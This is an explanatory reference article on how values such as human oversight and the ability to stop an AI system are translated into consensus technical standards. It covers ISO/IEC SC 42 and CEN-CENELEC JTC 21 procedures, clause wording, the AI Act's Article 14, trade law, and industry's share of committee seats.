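# Can safety values survive translation into consensus technical standards for AI?

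## What a consensus standard is, and when a value keeps its force in one

A technical standard is a document that sets out an agreed way of doing something, so that different people can do it the same way each time. Standards cover things like the shape of a plug, the format of a web page and the strength of a ladder. Standards bodies, which write these documents by an agreed procedure, now also write them for artificial intelligence (AI). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its counterpart for electrical and electronic technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), do so through a joint committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up their own joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. It drafts standards to support the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI.

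This arrangement is convenient for lawmakers because they can agree that an AI system must be safe, fair or under human oversight and leave a committee to decide later what engineers have to build. Suppose a law demands human oversight of a system that ranks applications for welfare benefits. The committee might take this to mean an official who approves each decision, an official who can reverse a decision the following week, or a manual that explains to officials how the ranking works. The word "oversight" covers all three, but the applicant is much worse off under the last. The committee's choice depends a good deal on who its members are. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) observes in *Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies* (2023) that standards reflect the interests and values of the people who take part in writing them.

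A value keeps its force in a consensus standard when the requirements based on it still rule out conduct that violates it. A committee can follow its whole procedure and name the value in the standard's title, yet still publish requirements that allow such conduct.

### From proposal to published standard

Since 5 October 2026, ISO and IEC have worked from a single rulebook, the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*. ISO (2026) told its members in a circular that the new edition replaces several older supplements, including the one that governed JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42. The rulebook divides a project into seven stages (ISO/IEC, 2026). The "national bodies" in the table are the members of ISO and IEC, one for each country.

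| Stage | Document | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Preliminary work item | A committee explores an idea for up to 24 months |
| Proposal | New work item proposal | National bodies vote on whether to start the project |
| Preparatory | Working draft | Experts in a working group write the text |
| Committee | Committee draft | National bodies comment, and the committee must respond to every comment |
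| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | National bodies vote over 12 weeks and may still ask for technical changes |
| Approval | Final draft | National bodies vote over six weeks on a text now closed to technical changes |
| Publication | International Standard | ISO and IEC correct remaining errors and publish |

A project has 36 months to reach the approval stage, with one possible extension of up to 12 months. If it misses that deadline, the central office cancels it. The wording is easiest to change while the working group drafts and the national bodies comment. Anyone who first reads a clause in the final draft can vote for or against the whole document but cannot change its wording. Weak wording can then last for years. Under maintenance rules that apply from May 2027, a first edition may stand for up to five years before the committee has to review it, and each confirmation can add up to 12 more.

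Committees move from one draft to the next by consensus. ISO and the IEC both use the definition in the IEC's online vocabulary, Electropedia (*consensus*, 2013). It defines consensus as general agreement, with an "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important group of stakeholders, after a process that tries to take account of everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus need not mean unanimity.

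Much hangs on who applies that definition. ISO/IEC give the job to the committee's leadership, and above all to its chair. An objection counts as sustained opposition only if someone voices it in a minuted meeting, if an important part of a concerned interest maintains it, and if it is incompatible with the position of the rest. The leadership also decides, case by case, which interests are "concerned". When it finds sustained opposition it must try in good faith to resolve it, but it need not succeed, and the rulebook expressly denies objectors a veto. So if an organisation of disabled users objects alone to a feeble clause on human oversight, the chair may conclude that no important part of the concerned interests shares the objection, record it, and carry on. The same rule prevents a single manufacturer from blocking a strong clause. (Formal ballots follow separate voting rules.)

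### What a clause can require

The force of a clause in a standard depends largely on whether it uses "shall", "should" or "may". Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing in the newsletter of KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standardisation, explain that "shall" marks a requirement, from which nobody who claims to follow the standard may deviate. "Should" marks a recommendation, and "may" a permission. Here, a normative clause means a part of a standard that an organisation must meet in order to claim conformity, and it usually contains "shall". ISO and IEC also publish Technical Reports, which are not allowed to contain requirements or recommendations, so no product could fail to conform to a Technical Report on human oversight, however detailed the report was.

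A "should" can still carry some force. Miesner and Mattiuzzo warn that judges and business partners may decide, after something has gone wrong, that a company knew of a non-mandatory passage and ought to have followed it. They want committees to decide whether a requirement is necessary and, if it is not, to consider leaving the passage out. A recommendation that gains force only in a lawsuit does so after the person it protects may already have been harmed.

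A "shall" can set either a process requirement or an outcome requirement. A process requirement obliges an organisation to do something, such as assess a risk, without specifying the result. An outcome requirement states what the product must achieve, so that a test can show failure. "The provider shall assess the risks that arise if an operator cannot interrupt the system" is a process requirement, and a provider can meet it in full and still sell a system that nobody can interrupt. That system would fail an outcome requirement such as "The system shall halt within two seconds of the operator's command".

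Committees still have good reasons to prefer process requirements. JTC 21's draft standard on human oversight is not specific to any sector, according to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. A requirement to stop within two seconds might suit a warehouse robot, but it means little for software that scores loan applications, and a sudden halt could be dangerous in a system that helps keep an aircraft level. Requiring providers to look for hazards may also reveal some that no committee foresaw. But unless the clause also requires them to bring the risk below a stated level, they can complete the assessment and change nothing.

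Management system standards cover how an organisation runs itself, not what its products do, and they rely heavily on process requirements. The best known for AI is ISO/IEC 42001. In its published answers on AI Act standards, the European Commission accepts that ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation set up an AI management system, but finds that its goals and definitions don't align with the quality management system the Act requires. The Commission therefore asked for a separate European standard.

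Conformity assessment is the check that a product or organisation meets the requirements. The provider or an outside body may carry it out, and either one needs criteria to assess against. ISO/IEC 17007, whose second edition appeared in February 2026, is a guide for drafters on this point. The scope of its final draft, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), distinguishes the requirements for the object being assessed from the methods for checking them, such as tests, and from the rules of the scheme under which assessors work. If a committee writes a requirement but omits the method, each assessor has to invent one, and a provider can then choose the assessor whose method is most lenient.

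### How a voluntary standard becomes hard to avoid

Most standards are voluntary, but OHCHR describes them as constraining behaviour, because a company that ignores the accepted way of doing things struggles to compete. Some governments make conformity compulsory, particularly where safety is at stake, and others accept it as evidence that a company has behaved lawfully. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade adds to the pressure by giving international standards a special status. When a hospital or a ministry names a standard in a call for tenders, every "shall" in it becomes a condition of winning the contract, even for suppliers who never sat on the committee that wrote it.

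EU law has a more formal mechanism, the harmonised standard. This is a European standard that a standards body writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that anyone who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. According to the Commission, this "presumption of conformity" shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who must show that a product does not comply.

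Human oversight is one of ten areas in which the Commission has asked for such standards under the AI Act. Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as observers and review the finished text, but they do not draft it. A provider may ignore a harmonised standard and argue its own case for compliance, but few will want the expense. For most providers, the committee's wording will probably be the only version of the legal duty their engineers work from.

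### A person must be able to stop the system

The requirement that a person be able to stop an AI system, and that the system then stop, is simple enough to trace from law to certificate. In law, it starts with Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems, those whose uses the Act treats as a serious danger to health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, after that year's amendments. Under paragraph 4(e), the people who oversee such a system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state".

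This is unusually concrete for a statute because it names a device and an end state, but the text around it is looser. The duty holds only "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider has to build oversight measures into the system "when technically feasible", and it may instead identify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to put in place. These qualifiers have legitimate uses. An insulin pump that cuts out may harm the patient, so someone has to work out what a safe state is for that device. But Article 14 contains no time limit, no definition of a safe state and no rule about who judges feasibility, so the standard has to supply them.

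A non-binding guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI supervisory agency shows how far readings of the same words can differ. Within some thirty pages, it turns a duty to be able to stop a system into a duty to describe how to stop it. AESIA (2025) says that a system, whatever its level of autonomy, "must have a mechanism that allows its immediate deactivation". Elsewhere it accepts a mechanism "and/or an associated procedure". The guide also lists documents that can help to show compliance, and for interruption these are technical and user manuals that describe the mechanism or procedure. A provider could supply those manuals even if its stop button had never worked. AESIA offers the guide as an introduction until harmonised standards arrive, so it would be unfair to treat the list as a finished test.

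A strong clause might read: "The system shall have a stop control within reach of the person overseeing it. When that person uses the control, the system shall cease all actions and outputs within the time this standard sets for its class, enter a predefined safe state, and remain there until a person restarts it. The assessor shall verify this by operating the control in normal use, at full load and during a simulated fault." An empty clause might read: "The provider should consider, as appropriate, procedures for interrupting the system, and shall document its considerations." Both could appear under the heading "Human oversight", and a vendor could credibly cite either in a sales brochure.

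### Five questions for any clause

Five questions bring out the difference. They are this reference's own working test, and no standards body has adopted them.

1. Is the clause mandatory?
2. Can a product or organisation fail it?
3. Can an outsider check it?
4. Does failure cost anything?
5. Can the people it protects contest its interpretation?

The word "shall" does not necessarily make a whole clause mandatory. The empty stop clause uses "shall" for the paperwork but "should" for stopping the system. A mandatory clause may also be impossible to fail. A provider that must "document its considerations" passes with a single page, whatever the page contains. A committee can check for this by trying to describe a product that would fail the draft. If nobody can think of one, the clause excludes nothing, and diligent auditing will not give it force.

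The remaining questions are matters of degree. An outside check needs access to the system, a test that others can repeat, and the text of the standard. The German standards body, DIN, sells JTC 21's human oversight draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from €105.20 a copy, and it took public comments until 7 October 2026. That price is negligible for a manufacturer, but it adds up for a patients' association that follows a dozen such drafts. A value can keep its force even when providers assess themselves, provided that someone else can access the system and repeat the test.

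The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, on providers that breach their obligations for high-risk systems. The fine is for breaking the law, though, and a provider that departs from a harmonised standard has not necessarily done so. It loses the presumption of conformity but may still show that it complies by other means. Outside such a legal scheme, a provider that fails to meet a standard loses its certificate and any contracts that depended on it, so the financial loss can range from nothing to a large sum.

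A clause can meet all of these criteria and still be unwise. A rule that every medical device must shut off instantly would be mandatory, testable and backed by serious penalties, but it could kill someone who depends on an insulin pump. This is one reason to ask whether the people a clause protects can dispute its interpretation, since they tend to be the first to learn when an interpretation causes problems.

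At ISO and IEC their position is weak. The 2026 rulebook introduces a procedure for clarifying a published standard, with an answer due within four weeks once the responsible group accepts a request. Requests may come from national bodies, committees, the central management, organisations that assess conformity, and "category A" liaison organisations, which must be non-profit and have a membership open worldwide or across a broad region. A certification company can therefore ask whether "immediately" permits a ten-minute shutdown, but a worker whom the machine injured in the ninth minute, or a local campaign group, cannot ask unless one of the entitled bodies takes up the matter. A clarification may not add or change any normative content, so a point that the committee left vague stays vague until the next revision. Only national bodies can appeal against a committee's decisions, and they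 must do so within eight weeks. The AI Act gives the worker another route, a complaint to the national market surveillance authority, but if the provider followed a harmonised standard, the authority has to overcome a presumption of conformity.

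## Choosing the standards body

Someone who wants a standard to require that a person be able to stop an AI system can take that requirement to several organisations besides ISO and IEC. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, writes standards for telecommunications and now for AI. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association with its own standards arm, and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) works alongside CEN and CENELEC. The main bodies for protocols, the rules by which computers exchange messages, are the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). A joint database of ITU, ISO, IEC, IEEE and other partners gives access to more than 700 AI standards and technical reports, according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel*.

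| Body | Members | Who decides | Cost of joining | Are the texts free? | Possible legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | National standards bodies, one per country | National bodies vote | Each national body sets its own terms | Mostly not | None by itself, but trade law favours it |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | European national standards bodies | National bodies, with votes weighted by country | Each national body sets its own terms | Mostly not, but harmonised standards in EU law must be free to access | Presumption of conformity with the AI Act, after citation |
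| ETSI | Companies, public authorities, research bodies, associations | Members; national bodies vote on European Standards | Annual fee by size | Yes | Presumption of conformity, if the Commission requested the standard and cites it |
| ITU | States; companies, universities and others have fewer rights | Only states vote | For non-state members, CHF 1,987.50 to 31,800 a year (2023) | Mostly | None until a state adopts it, but trade law favours it |
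| IEEE | Individuals and companies | Working groups draft, then volunteers ballot | Membership fees | Some | None by itself; laws and contracts can refer to it |
| IETF | No formal membership; individuals take part | Chairs judge "rough consensus", then a steering group approves | Nothing by email; meetings usually charge a fee | Yes | None by itself; vendors choose whether to adopt it |
| W3C | Companies, universities, NGOs and others | Groups seek consensus, then members review | Annual fee by size and country | Yes | None by itself; laws can refer to it |

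The ITU fees are those OHCHR recorded in 2023, when large companies from rich countries paid the most and universities and small firms from developing countries paid the least. The fee may be the smaller part of the cost. OHCHR also points to travel, often for many weeks a year, and to the experts many organisations must hire to represent them. A charity can join an IETF mailing list for free but may have nobody with the time or training to follow it. ITU's *Comparative study* (2025), a review of how standards bodies handle human rights, describes access to many of them as effectively "pay-to-play".

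Membership rules can also keep out people who could afford the fee. At ISO and IEC, a patients' association has to persuade its national body to nominate its expert or pass on its comments. At ITU, states can object to the membership of particular non-state organisations. Some groups participate by joining a state's delegation instead, which OHCHR considers untenable once the group and the government want different things. An engineer can submit a draft directly to the IETF, but the IETF cannot give it the legal effect of a harmonised standard.

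The right body for a stop requirement depends on how the stop might fail. JTC 21 suits the case where a hospital might buy a system with no working stop control, because it has the most influence over providers who sell in the EU. ETSI can also write harmonised standards, but the Commission addressed its AI Act request to CEN and CENELEC. If a stop command might instead get lost between an operator at one company and a software agent on another company's servers, the two systems need a common message format, which is work for the IETF. The IETF could define a message that means "halt" and a reply that confirms it, but it could not make anyone implement them, since its protocols succeed, as ITU puts it, "by adoption rather than mandate".

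A text can also move from one standards body to another. The W3C's accessibility guidelines have no legal force of their own, but the European standard EN 301 549 incorporates them. Public bodies in the EU can use that standard to show that their websites comply with accessibility law.

### What SC 42 has published

At a plenary meeting in Vladivostok in 2017, JTC 1 decided to create SC 42. It appointed Wael William Diab of the United States as chair, and his term runs until the end of 2027. The American National Standards Institute provides the secretariat. The committee first met in Beijing in April 2018. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024), the committee responded to comments on the plans from ISO's management board by passing a resolution that put "societal concerns" on its programme of work. Ethics was therefore part of its work from the start. So was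 big data, which it took over from an older JTC 1 group and which several of its documents still cover.

In December 2020 ISO listed six published SC 42 standards. By June 2026 the ISO catalogue had 43 published documents and 49 in development. The main published ones are these:

| Type | Main publications |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary and concepts | ISO/IEC 22989 (terminology), 23053 (framework for machine learning systems), 12792 (taxonomy of transparency) |
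| Guidance | ISO/IEC 23894 (risk management), 42005 (impact assessment), 38507 (governance), TR 24368 (ethical and societal concerns), TR 24027 (bias) |
| Management systems | ISO/IEC 42001 (AI management system), 42006 (requirements for the bodies that certify it) |
| Technical specifications and methods | ISO/IEC TS 8200 (controllability), TS 6254 (explainability), 24029-2 (formal methods for assessing robustness), 5259 series (data quality) |

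None of the 43 titles refers to a level of performance that a product has to reach, and 20 of them contain the word "overview", "guidance", "guidelines" or "framework". Titles are a crude guide to contents, but Schiff (2026) comes to a similar view of two SC 42 documents that might have been exceptions, one about robustness and the other about bias. His chapter, *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, draws on an analysis of over 500 AI standards. He writes that both documents introduce expectations about performance but often stop short of precise thresholds or binding targets. Both are Technical Reports, so they could not have contained a requirement anyway.

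The obvious place in SC 42 for a stop requirement would be ISO/IEC 42105, on human oversight. The committee agreed in April 2023 to ballot the project (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024), and by June 2026 the text had reached the final draft, too late for technical changes. Its title also begins with "Guidance", so anything it says about stopping may not be binding. ISO/IEC TS 22440-1 looks more promising. It covers functional safety, which means making sure that protective functions work when needed. Its title includes the word "Requirements", and it was still at the committee stage in June 2026. SC 42 is writing it jointly with the IEC subcommittee responsible for IEC 61508, the main functional safety standard for electronic systems.

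Blaming SC 42 for the missing numbers would be a little unfair, because its job is to write "horizontal" standards, which apply across sectors, and to guide committees that specialise in particular products. ISO's robotics committee is better placed to decide how fast a warehouse robot should stop. It has a formal liaison with SC 42, as do the committees for lifts and machinery safety. This division of labour protects people only if the sector committee sets a limit. Someone worried about one kind of machine may therefore achieve more in the committee for that sector than in SC 42.

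### Trade rules and the international route

Trade law gives governments a reason to prefer international standards. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that needs a technical regulation must base it on the relevant international standard, if one exists or is nearly finished. It may depart from the standard if the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as protecting human safety. A safety regulation that follows the international standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and a country that complains must rebut that presumption. Standards bodies that accept the code of practice annexed to the agreement have a similar duty to use international standards, and one accepted reason for departing from them is an "insufficient level of protection."

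The agreement does not list the bodies whose standards count as international. A WTO committee has adopted principles for developing such standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries. Critics cited by OHCHR object that the WTO in effect recognises only ISO, IEC and ITU, which excludes most organisations that write digital standards. A government could argue that an IEEE standard qualifies, since ITU describes IEEE's process as formally open under the WTO framework, but its case would be less certain than for an ISO, IEC or ITU standard.

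A weak international standard can make it harder to pass a strong national rule. Suppose SC 42 published a standard requiring a certain class of machine to stop within ten seconds. A country that wrote ten seconds into its law would have little to fear from a trade complaint, while one that required two seconds might have to explain to its trading partners why ten would not keep people safe. It could well win that argument, but a small regulator might decide it wasn't worth the effort.

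European bodies can also adopt ISO/IEC texts instead of writing their own. The Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN lets them develop a standard together and vote on it in parallel, and IEC and CENELEC have a similar arrangement. Once CEN or CENELEC adopts a European standard, its national members must publish it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. In 2022 SC 42 set up a group to look for JTC 21 projects that the two committees could develop jointly.

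The main argument for the international route is its reach. In September 2024 SC 42 had between 65 and 70 national bodies, including 25 observers, and more than a third of the national bodies came from developing countries. Many of those countries have no AI law and few specialists to draft one, so an SC 42 standard may be the only detailed text they have. With a common requirement, a manufacturer also doesn't need to design a different stop control for each market, which gives it a commercial reason to support the clause.

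Civil society is less well represented there, though. ISO lists 29 outside organisations in liaison with SC 42, most of them industry associations, technical organisations or intergovernmental bodies. The clearest exceptions are Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, though the last has only category C status, so it takes part at working-group level. By contrast, in the European system, four organisations representing workers, consumers, environmental groups and small businesses receive EU funding and have a formal right to give opinions on CEN-CENELEC drafts.

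An international standard may also fit badly with the law. A committee writing for China, the EU and the US cannot assume that any one legal system applies, so it may refer to whatever law is in force locally. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, NGOs, academics and investors, objects to AI standards that defer to "applicable legal requirements", because human rights protections then vary from country to country (*GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit*, 2025). A duty to provide a stop control "where applicable law requires it" would add nothing in a country without such a law. EU law may require more than the international standard does, as the Commission found with ISO/IEC 42001.

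Anyone mainly concerned with the EU should probably start with JTC 21 and offer the text to SC 42 afterwards. For products sold mostly elsewhere, SC 42 or a sector committee is the better place to start.

### Promises on human rights

The UN Human Rights Council's *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2021, resolution 47/23) places no duty on standards bodies that a drafter could use to hold one to its own promises or to those of the governments behind it. The resolution passed by 44 votes to none, with China, Eritrea and Venezuela abstaining. It asked OHCHR to consult experts on technical standard-setting and report back, which OHCHR did in 2023. It mentioned standards bodies only among the organisations whose views and work OHCHR should take into account.

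Two years later, the states behind a follow-up resolution added language on the "need to include a human-rights based perspective" in standard-setting, according to the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital (2023). The UN Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 59/11, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025), without a vote. OHCHR's *Technical Standards and Human Rights* (2026) lists 47/23 and 59/11 under "global and fresh commitments". That description is generous, because the Council's resolutions do not legally bind states or standards bodies.

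ISO, IEC and ITU launched the Seoul Statement at a summit in South Korea on 2 December 2025. The full text is in ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026). The three organisations committed to "actively incorporate socio-technical dimensions" in their work, meaning they would consider how AI interacts with people and society. They also committed to deepen understanding of how standards and human rights affect each other, strengthen an inclusive community of participants, and work with the public and private sectors on training. They added that international standards "should be developed considering human rights throughout the AI lifecycle".

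The Seoul Statement would not pass careful review as a draft standard, because it relies on "should", sets no deadline and offers no way to complain. A committee could discuss human rights at every meeting, publish a stop clause with no "shall" in it, and break none of the statement's commitments. Delegates can still quote the statement, though. ITU found that expert communities at ISO tend to see human rights discussions as "too political", and a chair who rules them out of order on that ground now has to contradict the leadership of ISO, IEC and ITU.

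ITU's comparison suggests that practice is some way behind the promises. It draws on documents and on conversations with the organisations' own staff in September and October 2025, so it probably shows them in a favourable light. Even so, ITU found that monitoring was limited and largely voluntary, with little evidence that people used the existing guidance. The IETF, for example, requires a section on security in every specification but has no equivalent rule for human rights. ETSI was preparing a proposal for three checkpoints: when members approve a project, when the draft is mature, and just before publication. At each one, participants would ask whether the work was likely to affect human rights. If so, ETSI would recommend consulting an expert, but participants could presumably proceed without one.

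In July 2026, ITU's members were discussing something similar. OHCHR described draft guidelines with 15 screening questions for participants to answer before work starts, once a draft exists and again before adoption, along with a paragraph on human rights considerations. OHCHR was still collecting comments on the guidelines.

States have binding duties under human rights treaties. In OHCHR's reading, a state must not propose or support a standard that would probably lead to arbitrary interference with privacy, and it must disregard any standard incompatible with human rights law. It keeps these duties when it delegates rule-making to a standards body. They apply most directly at ITU, where states vote, and less directly at ISO and IEC, where some national members are private organisations. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies have a responsibility to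 respect human rights when they help write standards, but the Principles are not law. A campaigner who loses the argument over a stop clause therefore cannot enforce the Seoul Statement against the committee, though she may have a case against her own government if it supported a version that violates its treaty obligations.

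## Getting a seat: who writes AI standards

A campaigner has a better chance of winning the argument over a stop clause if she is present when the committee drafts it. She cannot join JTC 21 as an individual, because its members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, such as DIN in Germany, AFNOR in France and BSI in the United Kingdom. She first has to register with her national body, which usually charges a membership fee, and ask to join its "mirror committee", the national group that follows JTC 21's work and agrees the country's position. The national body can then send her to JTC 21 as a delegate, who presents that position at plenary meetings, or as an expert, who helps to draft in one of the five working groups. Experts in a working group speak for themselves and their employers, but the national bodies vote on the finished draft.

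This route is open to everyone in principle, but newcomers may struggle to find it. In a 2024 survey for an EU forum on standardisation, *Workstream 3 NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)*, eight of the 14 member states that answered had no office or contact person to help small firms, civil society or academics take part. A non-profit expert said it took nine months just to get access to JTC 21's documents, according to *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU.

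There are three other ways to influence a JTC 21 draft, none of which carries a vote.

| Route | Who qualifies | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| National body | Anyone who meets the body's terms | A say in the national vote; possible nomination as delegate or expert |
| "Annex III" organisation | One EU-funded organisation each for consumers, workers, the environment and small firms | Observer in the committee, expert in any working group, formal opinions on drafts |
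| Liaison organisation | Groups with member organisations in at least four CEN-CENELEC countries | Participation in the committee's work |
| Public enquiry | Anyone in a member country | Comments on a nearly finished draft, which the national body may or may not pass on |

Annex III of the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation sets the conditions for the four funded organisations. Each needs mandates from organisations in at least two-thirds of EU member states. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a study for the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) presented these conditions to a workshop of civil society groups with relevant expertise. None of the groups met the Annex III condition, and fewer than a quarter met the condition for liaison organisations.

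Access has improved since then. In Galvagna's 2022 interviews, participants could name only one liaison organisation in JTC 21, the AI auditing group ForHumanity. At the November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen, ForHumanity attended alongside Equinet, a network of equality bodies, and the 5Rights Foundation, which works on children's rights online, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter Edition 12* (2025). SaferAI, another non-profit, came as part of a national delegation.

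### One company in several delegations

A company can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch. If it has offices in seven countries, its staff can sit on seven mirror committees, help form seven national positions and put themselves forward as experts from each country, while a patients' charity with one office can do this in only one. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a large company can settle a problem in the national committees before it reaches the European level.

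Holding several seats also helps a company in the working groups, where the leadership has to judge whether opposition to a clause is broad enough to matter. One expert described seeing people from seven countries raise their hands and offer much the same opinion, before realising that "they all have the same line manager". At meetings, experts give only their name and country. According to the European Commission, the member list on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform also omits employers and shows only the national body that appointed each person. If seven employees of one company object to a two-second limit on stopping, the convenor, who runs the working group, may mistake this for opposition from seven countries.

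It is even harder to tell whose interests consultants represent, since they don't have to declare this publicly. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's sources suggested that large corporations pay consultants to sit on national committees in countries where the companies have no office. This claim rests on the accounts of insiders, many of them anonymous, and is hard to check while the consultants' clients remain secret.

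The same investigation found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei in JTC 21, and two from Amazon. Most of the European companies it identified had one. Microsoft staff regularly head at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. Microsoft hosted a JTC 21 plenary in its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November.

The hosting is weak evidence of undue influence. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) points out that the national body chooses the venue and that a university hosted the plenary after Dublin. Heading a delegation probably matters more. The head may not depart from the position agreed at home, but usually has the time and standing to influence it. A delegate also has some latitude in how to present the position. One JTC 21 expert said that a delegate can abstain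 in a way that gets everyone else to object.

### Counting the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of who sits on JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, and added others whom colleagues' posts or conference profiles described as members. It found 143 people:

- 54 from corporations
- 24 from consultancies
- 23 from academia and think tanks
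- 13 from civil society
- 29 who fell outside these groups

Corporations and consultancies account for 78 of the 143, or 55%. The European Commission seemed to agree in January 2025, acknowledging that industry "still represents the majority of participants". It had no official figures, but it put the number of registered experts at more than 200.

The European Commission later gave a different picture in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. It cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had launched on 14 March 2025. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

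The two counts could both be right. If JTC 21 had 200 experts, Corporate Europe Observatory missed 57 of them. If none of the 57 worked for a company or consultancy, the industry share would fall from 55% to 39%. It would stay below half if at most 21 of them did. If the 57 resembled the experts who were identified, the share would still be 55%.

Differences in categories may explain more of the gap than the missing people do. Corporate Europe Observatory counts consultants with industry, but a self-employed consultant who filled in the questionnaire might well have ticked "independent". Moving all 24 consultants out of the industry category leaves corporations with 38% of the same 143 people and everyone else with 62%. The dispute would then depend on whom the consultants work for, which cannot be determined from either count.

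Both methods could also have missed some groups more than others. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to think that some members are more likely than others to report their membership online. But consultants may be more likely to do so than civil servants, because mentioning JTC 21 on LinkedIn can win them business. The questionnaire covers only those who answered it. ETUC (2025), which chairs the task group, planned to compare the answers with attendance records from plenary meetings, which would have been a useful check. The results appeared on an internal platform that August, and ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter Edition 10* (2025) promised a public summary in the next issue. Edition 12 eventually described the survey's topics but gave no figures. Outsiders cannot verify the "more than half" claim until CEN and CENELEC publish the answers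 and the response rate.

A wider group of people also influences the standards. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) puts the number of contributing experts at over 1,000, including those in the national bodies. The national committees decide how each country votes, so their membership matters at least as much as JTC 21's. Few national bodies publish their member lists, but Corporate Europe Observatory examined three that do. Industry held more than half the places on AFNOR's AI committee, and civil society held 4%. At BSI, two of 89 members came from civil society, and in the Netherlands, 30 of 52 came from industry.

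### Who holds the pen

Even with a perfect headcount, we would know little about who wrote a particular clause. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. One of those five can propose the first wording of a stop clause, and anyone who wants to change it then has to argue for the change.

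Drafting often starts from an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on shutting down its systems can submit it the same week. If the policy says "within a reasonable time", a campaigner who wants a two-second limit has to explain why the existing text is inadequate, possibly in several meetings. She would be in a stronger position if she submitted a finished clause of her own, including a test. In September 2025, JTC 21's working group on trustworthiness was still expecting contributions on human oversight, including from civil society organisations.

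Editors of international standards have a similar head start, because more than a third of the standards that JTC 21 had under development in late 2024 closely resembled ISO/IEC ones. Corporate Europe Observatory found a named editor for seven of these ISO/IEC standards, and six of the seven editors represented corporations. One of them, a Microsoft employee, had edited ISO/IEC 42001 and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management.

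Still, the editor's side does not always win. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large US technology companies pushed for ISO/IEC 42001 to serve as the quality management standard under the AI Act. Others objected that it did not fit the Act, and the Commission came to the same conclusion. After more than a year of delay, the two sides agreed to go through the text line by line and change whatever did not suit the Act.

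The same expert described a fight over the word "risk". Under the ISO/IEC definition, a company could have weighed risks to people's rights against risks to its own opportunities and profit. For example, a factory owner might have counted lost production as a reason not to fit a stop control. The expert said nobody challenged the definition in SC 42 until JTC 21 had to consider it as part of a regulatory framework.

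Influence also depends on regular attendance. Philippe Saint-Aubin, who represents ETUC, told Galvagna that each standard takes two to ten hours a month, with the most time needed when the group is resolving comments. At ten hours each, following ten standards would take 100 hours a month. He advised joining during the early, less important stages, because the group tends to disregard people who appear only when decisions are due. JTC 21's draft on risk management attracted more than 1,300 comments and its draft on quality management more than 1,100. An organisation that submits a good comment but misses the call where the group discusses it may have nobody there to defend it. The workload is hard on regular participants too. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025) reported that JTC 21 issued a paper in March 2025 on managing stress among its experts.

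Late in 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to set up small groups of "already active experts" to finish six badly delayed standards more quickly. The full working groups would then receive the texts for information and final comments. Some experts objected, and the chair drew up a plan to take account of their concerns, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter Edition 11* (2025). Small groups are a sensible way to finish a late document, but limiting membership to active experts favours organisations that could already afford to take part.

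### What keeps civil society out

Civil society groups in Galvagna's survey mentioned time most often as a barrier, and none was certain it could spare the hours. Her study also describes opaque procedures, unfamiliar jargon and a lack of interest among the groups. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, asked a coalition of fifteen organisations specialising in AI policy how to reword vague requirements in the AI Act, and got no feedback. Saint-Aubin found that national trade unions gave AI standards a lower priority than standards on health and safety or human resources, a problem that more money alone would not solve.

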